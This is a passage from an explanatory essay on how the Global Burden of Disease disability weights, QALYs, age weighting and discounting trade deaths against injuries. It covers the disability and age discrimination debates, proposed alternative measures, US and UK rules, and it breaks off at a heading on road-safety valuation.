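That line has no point for death, because respondents never compared an ill person with a dead one. To turn positions on it into weights between 0 and 1, Salomon and colleagues used a second kind of question about 30 of the conditions. Respondents judged which of two health programmes produced the greater overall health benefit, where one might save lives and the other prevent a disease. This resembles the person trade-off, except that respondents judged health benefits rather than which programme deserved priority.

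Only some of the online respondents answered these questions. They had volunteered, often after hearing about the survey through scientific journals or professional networks, and 93% of the whole online sample had higher education. The GBD's weighting of disability against death therefore has a much weaker basis than one would expect from the total of 30,230 respondents.

Attempts to improve the link to death have failed. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Many of them seemed to have answered the programme questions at random, so the researchers kept using the 2010 answers to link disability weights to death. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a later survey of 37,318 people, had the same problem and also reused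 the 2010 answers.

The paired comparisons give more consistent results across countries. Each country's results in the 2010 round had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. But countries can agree closely overall and still differ widely on particular conditions. The Japanese weight for a moderate acute infection was 0.424, compared with 0.051 in the GBD's 2013 round. It was also higher than the Japanese weight for a severe infection, 0.242, so something other than severity must have influenced the answers.

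Salomon and colleagues also checked whether duration affects people's judgments when they compare two people with health conditions. They told some respondents that both conditions would last a week and others that both would last for life. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.981. This supports using one weight for short and long illnesses, but it is a limited test of whether weights are independent of duration, because respondents never compared conditions of different lengths or said how much life they would give up.

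### One spinal injury, two weights

A spinal cord lesion below the neck typically paralyses the legs. In the 2010 round, the weight for a treated lesion was 0.047 (uncertainty interval 0.029 to 0.072). A moderate acute infection had a weight of 0.053, so a day with the infection counted as a slightly greater loss of health than a day with paralysed legs.

The description that respondents read had left out incontinence. Salomon and colleagues added it for the 2013 round, and the disability weight rose to 0.296 (interval 0.198 to 0.414).

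If someone has this injury at 25 and lives for another 58 years, the injury counts as 0.047 × 58, or about 2.7 DALYs, under the first weight and 0.296 × 58, or about 17.2, under the second. A death at 25 with the same 58 years ahead counts as 58 DALYs under both, so one death equals about 21 injuries before the rewording and about 3.4 after it. These figures assume that the injury does not shorten life. If it does, each injury also adds years of life lost.

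The choice for a road-safety program that could prevent either one such death or ten such injuries therefore depends on the weight. Under the 2010 weight, the ten injuries amount to about 27 DALYs, so preventing the death looks better, but under the 2013 weight they amount to about 172, so preventing the injuries looks better.

The new European respondents probably don't explain the change. Across the 185 conditions whose descriptions stayed the same, the old and new weights had a correlation of 0.992, and no weight changed by more than 0.13. The weight for the spinal injury changed by 0.249. Weights for other conditions also changed sharply after rewording, as the table shows. The table includes blindness, whose description stayed the same, for comparison.

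| Condition | 2010 weight | Cases per death | 2013 weight | Cases per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated spinal cord lesion below the neck | 0.047 | 21.3 | 0.296 | 3.4 |
| Treated spinal cord lesion at the neck | 0.369 | 2.7 | 0.589 | 1.7 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 30.3 | 0.215 | 4.7 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 5.1 | 0.187 | 5.3 |

Rewording also removed an oddity in the weights for amputations. In 2010, losing one arm, with or without treatment, had a weight of 0.130, while losing both arms with treatment had a weight of 0.044. After the researchers separated treated and untreated cases and revised the descriptions, the weights with treatment were 0.039 for losing one arm and 0.123 for losing both.

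The second spinal weight is probably better than the first, because respondents knew more about the injury when they judged it. It still depends on a short description that may omit other things, such as chronic pain. The published uncertainty interval for 2010 implies between 14 and 34 injuries per death, so an engineer who tested the whole range would not have tried 3.4. Statistical intervals cover variation in the answers, but the error here came from the question.

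### Age weights and discounting

Until 2010, the GBD also adjusted each lost year for the age at which the person would have lived it and for how far away it was. In the 1996 version, a year lived at age x had the weight

w(x) = C × x × e^(−βx)

where e is about 2.718, β is 0.04 and sets the age at which the weight peaks, and C is 0.1658, a constant that keeps the worldwide total close to what it would be without age weights. The weight is zero at birth, reaches 1.52 at age 25 and falls to 0.62 at 75.

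Discounting reduced the value of future years by 3% a year, so a year about 23 years away counted for half as much as the present one. With both adjustments, the years lost to a death at age a with l years remaining are the integral

YLL = ∫ w(x) × e^(−r(x−a)) dx, from x = a to x = a + l

where r is the discount rate, 0.03. This means adding up all the lost years after multiplying each by its age weight and its discount. The table applies the adjustments separately and together to a death at 25 that costs 58 years and a death at 75 that costs 12.

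| Method | Death at 25 | Death at 75 | Deaths at 75 per death at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 58.0 | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| 3% discounting only | 27.5 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| Age weights only | 60.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Both | 32.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |

Age weights make the 25-year-old's death count for more relative to the 75-year-old's, while discounting makes it count for less, because more of the younger person's lost years are far in the future. Together, the two adjustments reduce the loss from a newborn girl's death from 82.5 years to 33.1, almost the same as for the death at 25.

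Discounting can also change the balance between death and disability. Consider a one-year illness with a disability weight of 0.3. Without discounting, a death at 25 equals about 193 cases of the illness. With discounting, it equals about 93, because most of the health loss from the death lies in the future and nearly all the loss from the illness is immediate. For a lifelong injury that begins at 25, discounting reduces the losses from the death and the injury by the same proportion, so the number of injuries equal to one death is still 1 divided by the disability weight.

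The GBD dropped age weights and discounting in its 2010 round, and the World Health Organization (WHO) followed. Schroeder writes that the study's leader, Christopher Murray, at first supported discounting because he worried that without it, present generations might have to make excessive sacrifices for future ones, but that he and his colleagues later rejected that argument.

The unweighted, undiscounted DALY is still the standard in burden studies, according to Turner and colleagues. The GBD's 2023 round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, still divides DALYs into years lost to death and years lived with disability. The newest official figures, which WHO (2026) released in October, cover disease burden from 2000 to 2023.

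Cost-effectiveness studies still use discounting, and international guidelines commonly recommend a rate of 3% for both health and money. In its 2021 guidance, WHO asks analysts to report results both with health discounted at 3% and with no discount on health, because experts disagree. Turner and colleagues found that some cost-effectiveness studies also still use outdated GBD disability weights, or weights that the GBD never adopted. Two programs that both minimise "DALYs" can therefore have different objectives, so their designers need to state the DALY version, life table and discount rate they use.

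### A description of health or a value judgment?

Dropping the age weights was part of a larger change in what the DALY was meant to measure. The 1996 disability weights expressed how much society should value preventing a condition. Since 2010, GBD researchers have said that the weights measure only how much health a condition takes away.

Salomon and colleagues defend this by separating health loss from welfare loss. Someone who loses the use of their legs may lose more welfare in a country without disability insurance than in one with it, even though the loss of health is the same. A measure of health alone is therefore more likely to apply everywhere, and the agreement between their surveys fits this. Measuring only health also means that health researchers don't have to judge what makes a life go well.

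Critics reply that people may agree because the question is so narrow. When respondents judge who is healthier, they can regard a blind person as perfectly healthy while thinking that blindness would be terrible. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in WHO's update for 2004 to about 0.20 in the 2010 round, and Salomon and colleagues thought the switch from measuring welfare to measuring health might partly explain the drop. The change raised the number of lifelong cases of blindness that equal one death from fewer than two to about five. The lower weight may describe health fairly, but it is a poor guide to how much people would give up to keep their sight.

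The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a more basic objection, that health does not come in quantities of the kind the GBD tries to measure. Most people would agree that someone with a mild cold is healthier than someone in bed with pneumonia. Deafness and chronic back pain are harder to compare because they take away different things, and it seems hard to say which leaves a person healthier without deciding which loss matters more. Schroeder finds Hausman's argument persuasive. He replies that the weights may still not be value-laden in his strict sense, because the researchers were trying to measure a quantity, even if none exists, but this leaves open what a weight such as 0.296 measures.

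The survey results also suggest that respondents judged more than bodily function. The weight for complete hearing loss rose more than sixfold after the researchers mentioned difficulty communicating with and relating to other people, a difficulty that looks at least as much like a loss of welfare as a loss of health. Drug dependence received surprisingly high weights in 2010, including 0.641 for heroin and other opioids. Salomon and colleagues suspected that naming drug use as the cause had invited moral disapproval.

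Disability weights are hardest to read as descriptions of health when they compare a condition with death. A survey can perhaps establish that one living person is less healthy than another. But deciding how many cases of paralysis would equal a death requires judging how much a person with paralysis would lose by dying, and asking about "overall health benefit" doesn't remove that judgment. The order of the conditions is therefore easier to defend as a description than the exchange rates an optimiser uses to trade injuries against deaths.

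Other parts of the calculation involve value judgments however people interpret the weights. Murray chose a single life table for the whole world because national tables would have made the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali count for less than the same death in Paris. He also defended giving paraplegia the same weight everywhere, with or without ramps and lifts, arguing that only age and sex should affect how much a person's condition counts.

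The GBD has used two methods to combine disability weights when a person has more than one condition. In the 1990 study, Murray added the weights for unrelated conditions. He thought it unfair for blindness to count for less because the person already had another disability, though he acknowledged that some totals would exceed 1, the weight for death. The 2010 round instead multiplied together the fractions of health that remain with each condition, which keeps the combined weight from exceeding 1. Under this method, using the 2013 weights, going blind adds 0.187 to the burden of a person in full health. For someone who already has the treated spinal injury, it adds 0.187 × (1 − 0.296), or about 0.132, so preventing that person's blindness counts for about 30% less.

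## Are these weights unfair to disabled or older people?

A metric that gives less weight to a second disability can also give less weight to a disabled person's life. In *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities*, John, Millum and Wasserman imagine that Valentina and Deepak both need a liver transplant, and that either would live another 20 years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy, while Deepak is paraplegic and has a quality weight of 0.55. The transplant would give her 20 × 1.0 = 20 QALYs and him 20 × 0.55 = 11, so a program that maximises QALYs gives her the liver. It would do the same if his weight were 0.99, because when everything else is equal, any difference in QALYs decides the choice.

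DALYs can produce the same ranking, though less visibly. A burden study counts the same number of lost years for any death at 60, whether or not the person was disabled. The difference appears only when someone calculates how many DALYs a treatment would avert. Esposito and Hassoun, in *Measuring Health Burden without Discriminating Against the Disabled*, take a 60-year-old with a disability weight of 0.6 who has a heart attack and would otherwise live to 80. Saving this person prevents 20 years of lost life but adds 20 × 0.6 = 12 years lived with disability, so it averts 8 DALYs. Preventing a stroke that would leave a healthy 60-year-old with a weight of 0.7 for 20 years averts 14. A program that can do only one of these, and chooses the one that averts more DALYs, prevents the stroke and lets the first person die. If the heart-attack patient had been healthy before, saving them would have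 averted 20 DALYs and taken priority over preventing the stroke.

The weights can also favour disabled people. John and colleagues compare two patients: surgery would save Yin from paraplegia and Sam from an unstable ankle, which has a weight of 0.80. Over 40 years, Yin gains 18 QALYs and Sam gains 8, so Yin gets priority. People with severe conditions have more quality of life to gain, and they rank lower mainly when a treatment extends life without removing the disability.

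Pearson (2019), in *Why the Coming Debate Over the QALY and Disability Will be Different*, adds that health economists compare treatments for the same condition and don't use QALYs to choose which of two patients to save. Pearson was then president of the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US group that assesses whether drugs' prices match their benefits. Nielsen (2025), in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*, accepts that analysts usually work this way but replies that the principle of getting the most health for the money is still discriminatory. Pearson's defence applies to a national committee that approves a drug for everyone with a disease, but not to a program that ranks individual patients by expected QALYs, because that program makes the comparison Pearson says economists avoid.

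In Nielsen's example, disabled patients are disadvantaged by both shorter survival and lower quality weights. Ten patients could receive one treatment, and ten others could receive another. The first group includes one disabled person and the second includes five. Treatment gives each non-disabled patient 20 years and each disabled patient 15 years at a quality weight of 0.8, so the first group gains 192 QALYs and the second gains 160. Without the quality weights, the totals would be 195 and 175 life-years. Shorter survival therefore accounts for 20 QALYs of the 32-QALY gap, and the quality weights account for the other 12. Nielsen argues that shorter survival is the more acceptable reason for giving a group lower priority. On that view, a designer should remove the difference caused by the quality weights but could keep the difference caused by shorter survival.

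### Double jeopardy

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Harris. *QALYfying the value of life* (Harris, 1987) describes two patients who both want to live and are competing for the same treatment. One is an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia, and the other would have about five years of perfect health and then die. If the first patient's life adds up to fewer QALYs, that patient loses the treatment because of an injury that was already a misfortune, which Harris calls double jeopardy.

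Most people would choose a shorter healthy life for themselves over a longer one in severe discomfort, and this preference gives the QALY much of its appeal. Harris accepts that a doctor can use it to choose between two treatments for one patient, but argues that a preference about one's own life is no basis for deciding whose life a hospital should save. Someone who would give up three uncomfortable years for one healthy year hasn't agreed to die so that somebody else can have the healthy year.

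Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, defended the QALY with the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. They argued that self-interested people would choose to save whoever had most to gain from living. Pomona College's course notes, *QALYs and the original position*, include the expected-utility calculation that the paper left out. If we apply this calculation to the liver transplant, someone with an even chance of being Valentina or Deepak can expect 0.5 × 20 = 10 QALYs if the hospital maximises QALYs, and 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 11 = 7.75 if it tosses a coin.

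John and colleagues reply that people behind the veil are choosing between whole lives. In their example, the two patients are 40, the disabled one has been disabled since birth, and whoever gets treatment lives to 80. The table converts this example into QALYs.

| Whom the hospital saves | Disabled person's lifetime QALYs | Healthy person's lifetime QALYs | Average | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
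| The healthy person | 22 | 80 | 51 | 22 |
| The disabled person | 44 | 40 | 42 | 40 |

Behind a veil of ignorance, someone who maximises the average saves the healthy person, while someone who wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible, as Rawls thought people would, saves the disabled person. The veil can't settle the dispute because the answer depends on how much risk people would accept behind it. Harris rejected the whole approach, arguing that everyone who wants to live has an equal interest in living, and that people behind a veil could choose something unjust, such as slavery.

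Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord defend the QALY ranking differently in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*. Two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, will soon die unless treated, and only one can have treatment. Alice could live 45 more years, blind. Beth could live either 60 more years blind or 35 with full sight, and she strongly prefers the 35. Saving Alice provides a smaller benefit than giving Beth 60 years. Giving Beth the 60 years overrides her own wishes for no reason. Giving her the 35 sighted years means preferring them to Alice's 45 blind ones, which looks like discrimination, but Beckstead and Ord think this is the least bad option. John and colleagues answer that a smaller benefit can be worth choosing when it goes to someone worse off, and that Beth's preference gives her no right to a treatment that two people need. This reply seems right, but any rule that protects Alice must still sometimes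 produce less of what patients themselves want.

### Whose view of a disability counts?

All these examples assume a weight for the disability, and the size of that weight depends partly on who supplies it. People with disabilities often rate their lives higher than others expect. *Disability, discrimination and death* calls this the "disability paradox" and gives the example of children with cerebral palsy, who report being about as satisfied as other children.

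One explanation is that the public misjudges what living with a disability is like. People who imagine becoming paraplegic may think about the loss and overlook the friends, work and pleasures that would remain. John and colleagues take this view of most disabilities and consider the standard quality scores far too low. If they are right, patients' answers are better information than the public's.

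The other explanation is that people adapt to a real loss. Brock (1998), in *Ethical Issues in the Development of Summary Measures of Population Health Status*, argues that nobody has to be mistaken. A keen climber who loses the use of her legs may take up other projects and rate her life highly. Before the injury, she judged paraplegia by how badly it would damage her plans at the time, but she now judges it by her new plans. She can still agree that her earlier rating was right for the person she was. Better information wouldn't make the two ratings agree, so the designer of a metric has to choose between them.

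Adaptation also makes it risky to rely on satisfaction alone. Brock points out that women in a society that has long discriminated against them may not be dissatisfied with the poor health that results. If weights were based on their satisfaction, that injustice would count as a small harm.

The largest set of patient-based injury weights comes from *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* (Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues, 2016), which combined six studies of 29,770 injured adults in Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. If patients generally rated their state higher than the public did, these weights should have been lower than the GBD's. For patients admitted to hospital, they were instead higher in 22 of the 26 injury categories with enough cases, though clearly lower for severe brain injury and for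 spinal injury at the neck.

The table uses the weights at 12 months, which Gabbe and colleagues assumed would last for life. It shows how many lifelong cases equal one death if the injury does not shorten life.

| Injury, patients admitted to hospital | GBD 2013 weight | Cases per death | Patient-based weight | Cases per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 0.058 | 17.2 | 0.273 | 3.7 |
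| Severe chest injury | 0.047 | 21.3 | 0.162 | 6.2 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck | 0.296 | 3.4 | 0.356 | 2.8 |
| Spinal cord injury at the neck | 0.589 | 1.7 | 0.316 | 3.2 |
| Severe brain injury | 0.637 | 1.6 | 0.184 | 5.4 |

Patients reported their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, mostly on the EQ-5D, but the general public's preferences still determined the scores, so these numbers don't show what patients think their lives are worth. The descriptions of the injuries, however, now came from thousands of patients instead of the GBD's short summaries. The results therefore suggest that short descriptions make common injuries such as fractures seem too mild and some catastrophic ones too severe. An earlier study that Gabbe and colleagues cite similarly found that the public underestimated the effects of sprains and fractures but expected more disability after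 spinal cord injury than people with such injuries reported.

The low figure for severe brain injury needs particular caution. It is almost the same as the figure for moderate brain injury (0.186), the questionnaire has no question about memory or thinking, and the people worst affected may have been the least able to answer. Many hip fracture patients are old and frail, so some of the disability they report may come from other illnesses, despite an adjustment for age and sex.

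Some of the weights for people who went home from the emergency department were negative. Facial fractures scored −0.057, probably because these patients were already healthier than average. A researcher would treat this as an artefact, but an optimiser using the raw figures would count a mild facial fracture as a small improvement in health.

### The QALY trap

If we use patients' own ratings to make the weights fairer, any increase in the value of saving a patient reduces the value of curing them by the same amount. Suppose people with paraplegia rate life with it at 0.80 instead of 0.55. Saving Deepak would then produce 16 QALYs instead of 11, much closer to Valentina's 20. But curing his paraplegia would produce only 4 QALYs (20 × 0.20) instead of 9.

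Raising the weight to 1 counts the two lives as equal, but it also gives the cure no value. Suppose a hospital can rescue Deepak and, for a small extra cost, also restore the use of his legs. He gains 20 units either way, so a program that maximised the total would gain nothing by paying for the cure. The bioethicist Peter Ubel and colleagues wrote in 2000 that "the QALY model has us trapped".

The problem is deeper than the QALY formula. John and colleagues show this with three rescues:

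- I: save a healthy person, who stays healthy.
- II: save a disabled person and cure the disability.
- III: save a disabled person, who stays disabled.

Many people think I and III are equally valuable, since each saves a life. Most also think II is better than III, because a cure is worth something. These beliefs imply that II is better than I. Yet I and II have the same result, one person alive and in full health. Anyone who thinks identical results are equally valuable must give up one of the two earlier beliefs or transitivity, the rule that if II is better than III, and III is as good as I, then II is better than I.

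Ubel and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by treating rescue and cure as separate decisions, so that a cure has value on its own but adds nothing when it comes with a rescue. A health service would then pay more for a rescue followed by a separate cure than for a single treatment that did both, even though the patient gets the same benefit. The service could count the two treatments as one if they happened on the same day, but it would need a reason to count them separately if they were a week or a year apart.

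The philosopher Frances Kamm gives up transitivity. When all three rescues are possible, Kamm would rule out III and toss a coin between I and II. John and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency room where staff are about to toss a coin between a healthy patient and a chronically ill one. A third patient arrives, also chronically ill but curable. The staff send the first ill patient away and toss the coin between the other two. The patient sent away loses any chance of survival because someone else came in. A program could follow this rule, but it would be hard to explain to that patient's family.

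Others deny that disability makes life worse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that physical disability, like race or sex, can be a mere difference that makes life harder in some ways but not worse overall. John and colleagues find this more plausible for deafness than for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys muscle function and causes early death. Even on Barnes's view, becoming disabled can involve serious loss and disruption, so a planner would still have to weigh preventing that loss against saving lives.

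John and colleagues prefer a moderate form of prioritarianism, which gives a benefit more weight the worse off the recipient is. With the numbers above, each of Deepak's QALYs would need a weight of about 1.8 to put him level with Valentina. A cure would still have value, and a large enough benefit to a healthy person could still come first. However, somebody must also choose this weight, and only one value would make the two patients exactly equal.

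### What the repairs give up

In 2018 CVS Caremark, a company that manages drug benefits for insurers, announced a plan under which an employer could refuse to cover new drugs that failed a cost-per-QALY test. Disability groups protested. ICER responded with its own measure, the equal value of life years gained (evLYG), which gives every added year of life the same value whatever the patient's health. Lakdawalla and Doctor trace this principle to earlier work by the health economist Erik Nord and colleagues.

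Pearson acknowledges that the evLYG can overvalue life extension. In his example, one treatment adds five years of life without relieving a severe disability, and another adds three years in perfect health. Many patients would prefer the second, but the evLYG scores the first higher. ICER therefore reports both the evLYG and the QALY and lets decision-makers consider them together. An optimiser can use both only if someone has specified how to combine them.

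Health years in total (HYT) is meant to keep some value for the cure. *Health Years in Total*, by Basu, Carlson and Veenstra, adds length and quality of life instead of multiplying them. Each added year counts as 1 for everyone, and any improvement in quality during that year is added to that. The table applies the three measures to Pearson's comparison, assuming that the patient would die at once without treatment and that the untreated disability has a quality weight of 0.3.

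| Treatment | QALYs | evLYG | HYT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five more years, disability unchanged | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Three more years in full health | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 |

HYT gives the two treatments almost equal scores. It also gives Deepak and Valentina 20 units each for a transplant. But if surgeons could both save Deepak and cure him, he would score 20 + 9 = 29, while Valentina would still score 20. The program would then give him priority, even though both patients would have 20 years in full health. HYT avoids the trap by allowing identical results to have different values.

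*Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total*, by Paulden and colleagues, identifies another weakness in the measure. HYT can change the order of two treatments when a third becomes available, even if nobody chooses the third. *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, a reply, questions whether this should disqualify the measure, since real patients' preferences are inconsistent in the same way. That may be a fair description of patients, but it would be a serious defect in software, because a designer could change which patient a program saves just by adding an option.

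Esposito and Hassoun propose a similar repair for DALYs. Their measure has a fixed part for being alive and a variable part for health, and the fixed part is at least as large as the biggest possible change in health. In their example, one programme saves 40 disabled people and relieves disability in 60 others, while another only relieves disability, in 100 people. The second programme scores higher in DALYs, by 62 to 48 per year of benefit. On the new measure, with a value of 1 for each year alive, the first scores higher, by 74 to 62. They also note that capping all disability weights at 0.5 would make DALYs rank a year of anyone's life above a year's relief from any one disability, because saving the most disabled person would then avert at least half a DALY a year and no cure could avert more. The cap would do this by recording the worst disabilities as milder than survey respondents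 judged them.

Severity modifiers multiply the QALYs of patients who stand to lose the most health. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, introduced one in 2022. The multiplier is 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how many QALYs patients lose compared with people of the same age and sex, according to *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* by Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues. The Office of Health Economics' *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* lists the cut-offs for the 1.2 multiplier as a loss of 85% to 95% of expected future QALYs, or of 12 to 18 QALYs after discounting. Larger losses qualify for 1.7.

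This modifier does little to reduce double jeopardy. If Deepak and Valentina will both soon die without a transplant, they each lose nearly all their future QALYs and qualify for the 1.7 weight. Their scores become 18.7 and 34, so the ratio stays the same. A stable disability that removes 45% of someone's future QALYs is far below the 85% cut-off. The modifier was designed to favour severe illness, not to treat disabled and non-disabled lives equally.

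The choice of measure may matter less for ordinary drugs than the argument suggests. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that ICER's QALY and evLYG results had so far differed little, though gene therapies that greatly extend life could change that. Most treatments improve quality of life more than they extend life, so the two measures often give similar results. They differ most for lifesaving treatment of people who will remain disabled.

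### What the law allows

The first major legal test in the United States was Oregon's plan to extend Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, by ranking treatments and paying only for those above a cut-off. The state had used a telephone survey about quality of life to help build its list. In August 1992 the federal health department refused permission, saying the plan valued disabled lives less and would breach the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey-based judgments about quality of life, and the department approved a revised plan in March 1993. No court ever ruled on whether the original list was lawful.

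The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 created an institute to fund research comparing treatments, and barred it from using a cost-per-QALY threshold, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide what care is cost-effective. The act also barred Medicare, the public scheme for older people and some disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide what to cover. Nor can Medicare use the research in a way that gives less value to extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person.

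In *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019), the National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency, urged Congress to ban QALYs in both Medicare and Medicaid. It found that some agencies could not use QALYs while others used them frequently. The Council recommended methods such as multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each benefit of a treatment separately and then weights the scores. It conceded that many alternatives could also discriminate and that none did everything the QALY does. Multi-criteria decision analysis still needs weights, so adopting it would make the value judgments easier to see but would not remove them.

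In May 2024 the health department issued a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The rule took effect that July and bars those organisations from denying or limiting care by using any measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability. This closely matches the philosophical objection, since the rule targets the 11 in Deepak's case but still lets them count the 9 that a cure would be worth. It also covers any measure, assessment or tool, so a hospital could not avoid it by putting the discount in software. The House of Representatives had passed a broader ban on QALYs in federal health programmes that February, but the bill lapsed without a Senate vote. That left the Medicare restriction and the Section 504 rule as the main federal limits.

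Britain has kept the QALY but changed the rules for using it. In its *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), NICE recommended leaving the modifier unchanged and paying for more research on what the public wants. In a December 2025 trade agreement with the United States, the British government agreed to raise NICE's standard limit from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. The higher limit allows NICE to approve more drugs but doesn't change how much a year with a disability counts relative to a year without one.

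In 2026 NICE consulted on new public weights for the EQ-5D questionnaire. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* describes a test of these weights on 39 past decisions. Cancer drugs became better value for money, as did most other drugs that extend life. Non-cancer drugs that improved quality of life without extending life became worse value. One would expect this if the new weights put ill health closer to full health. It is the QALY trap on a national scale, because when life with an illness is rated more highly, relieving the illness adds less.

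### Age without age weights

Harris also accused QALYs of ageism. Saving a younger person usually adds more years, so a program that maximises life-years will usually save the younger of two people even if it gives every year the same weight. Schroeder's *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?* gives the example of a crash that kills a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old in a country where life expectancy is 80. The first death counts as 50 DALYs and the second as 40. The GBD therefore still favours the young, even though it dropped the age weights that also favoured them.

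The DALY's age weights, which favoured years lived between 9 and 54, relied partly on an argument about contribution to society. Anand and Hanson, in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both age-weighting and discounting unacceptable. If usefulness to others makes a year at 25 worth more than a year at 5, it should also make a surgeon's year worth more than an unemployed person's, which the DALY's designers never accepted. The weights applied to suffering as well as death, so a month of pain at 25 counted more than twice as much as a month of the same pain at 5, although the child would hardly suffer less.

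Age weights have some support in public opinion. Schroeder reports that most people, if forced to choose, would save a teenager before an infant, even though the infant probably has more years left. Counting every year equally would favour the infant. Many people would therefore also dispute a designer's choice to reject age weights because they are controversial.

The case for counting every year equally is that it applies one rule to everybody. Turner and colleagues sum this up with the economists' phrase "a QALY is a QALY is a QALY", meaning that a year counts the same whether a child or a pensioner gains it. Older people lose out only because they have fewer years to gain. Age also differs from disability in that almost everyone who is now old was once young and would have benefited from the same rule then, whereas most people born with a disability never live without it.

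Fair innings is a different reason to favour younger people. On this view, everyone should have the chance to live through the normal stages of life, so those who have not yet done so should come first. Suppose a fair innings is 70 years, and a hospital can give either five more years to a 60-year-old or eight more to a fit 75-year-old. Counting life-years favours the 75-year-old, while fair innings favours the 60-year-old, who has had less life. The weakness of fair innings is the cut-off, since people aged 69 and 71 have lived for nearly the same time but would get very different treatment.

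The health economist Alan Williams proposed a smoother version in 1997, which measured the innings in QALYs over a whole lifetime and gave more weight to people who could expect to fall short. This would help people with lifelong disabilities, because the low quality weight that counts against them in the usual QALY calculation would strengthen their claim. Someone who has lived 60 years at a quality weight of 0.55, for example, has had 33 QALYs, about half as many as a healthy person of 65, and so would get more weight.

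Harris ultimately held that every life counts equally, whatever its length. Holm explains in *The Contested Value of Life* (2024) that Harris at first accepted fair innings as a way to choose between otherwise similar patients but later rejected it completely. He argued that each of us stands to lose the rest of our life, that nobody knows how long that will be, and that a 70-year-old can want it as much as a 17-year-old does. In Harris's 1987 example, George could have seven more years, but his operation costs as much as five operations that would each give someone else one year. Maximising life-years would mean saving George, even though counting lives would favour the other five.

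The three views can favour different uses of the same budget. Suppose it could give either 60 more years to one 20-year-old or 15 more years each to three 70-year-olds. Counting life-years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 years to 45. Fair innings also favours the 20-year-old, while counting lives favours the three older people. If the money could save five 70-year-olds rather than three, counting life-years would favour the older group too, by 75 years to 60, but someone who believed firmly in fair innings could still choose to save the 20-year-old.

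Counting lives saved is difficult because doctors can save the same life many times. Holm gives the example of the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, when helpers working in shifts squeezed air into patients' lungs by hand. Each shift kept alive a child who would otherwise have died, but it would be odd to say that the helpers saved the child's life several times a day. John and colleagues describe two patients who can each gain 20 years for the same cost, one through a single procedure and the other through seven. A program that counted lifesaving procedures would give the second patient seven times the priority. It could instead count people alive on a certain date, but then postponing a death by one day could score as much as postponing it by 40 years.

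Harris also thought that saving lives should nearly always come before improving them. Holm objects that equal value does not mean unlimited value. A society owes its children an education, and it could not justify closing schools to pay for slightly more rescues. Holm adds that a health service would be treating people badly if it refused them hip replacements or pain relief. If life has a finite value, then some number of serious but non-fatal harms must equal a death, and we can't work out that number from Harris's view that lives are equal.

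The dispute over age entered US politics in 2003 through air-pollution policy. US regulators compare a rule's benefits with its costs using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money value of preventing one expected death in a population. In one of two estimates for the Bush administration's Clear Skies proposal, the Environmental Protection Agency used $3.7 million for people under 70 and 37% less, about $2.3 million, for those 70 or over. The reduction came from British survey research in the 1980s on how much people of different ages would pay to reduce a risk. Because fine-particle pollution kills mainly older people, the lower figure greatly reduced the estimated benefits of cleaner air.

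Supporters could say that the estimate followed what older people themselves would pay, and that older people had fewer years to lose. Critics called the adjustment the "senior death discount", and groups representing older Americans campaigned against it. In May 2003 the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman, said it would stop using the adjustment in its decisions. The White House budget office then advised other agencies against it too, partly because there was only weak evidence that people's willingness to pay falls with age.

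The discount was much smaller than the one built into an ordinary count of life-years. It made one death under 70 equal to about 1.6 deaths over 70, while the unadjusted DALY makes a death at 25 equal to 4.8 deaths at 75. The agency stated its ratio in dollars for an age group, so people could see it and object. The DALY's ratio is implicit in a life table, and a program that minimises DALYs applies it whenever it compares a younger person's death with an older person's.

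## How do road-safety engineers and regulators trade deaths against injuries?

Road-safety regulators in the United States also state their exchange rates in dollars. When the US Department of Transportation decides whether a new braking rule is worth its cost, it values each prevented death at the value of a statistical life (VSL) and each prevented injury at a fixed fraction of the VSL. Engineers who design car electronics or assess robotaxi safety rarely put a price on an injury. They sort harms into severity classes or count only the crashes above some cut-off, and both methods also imply exchange rates between deaths and injuries.

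### The price of a prevented death

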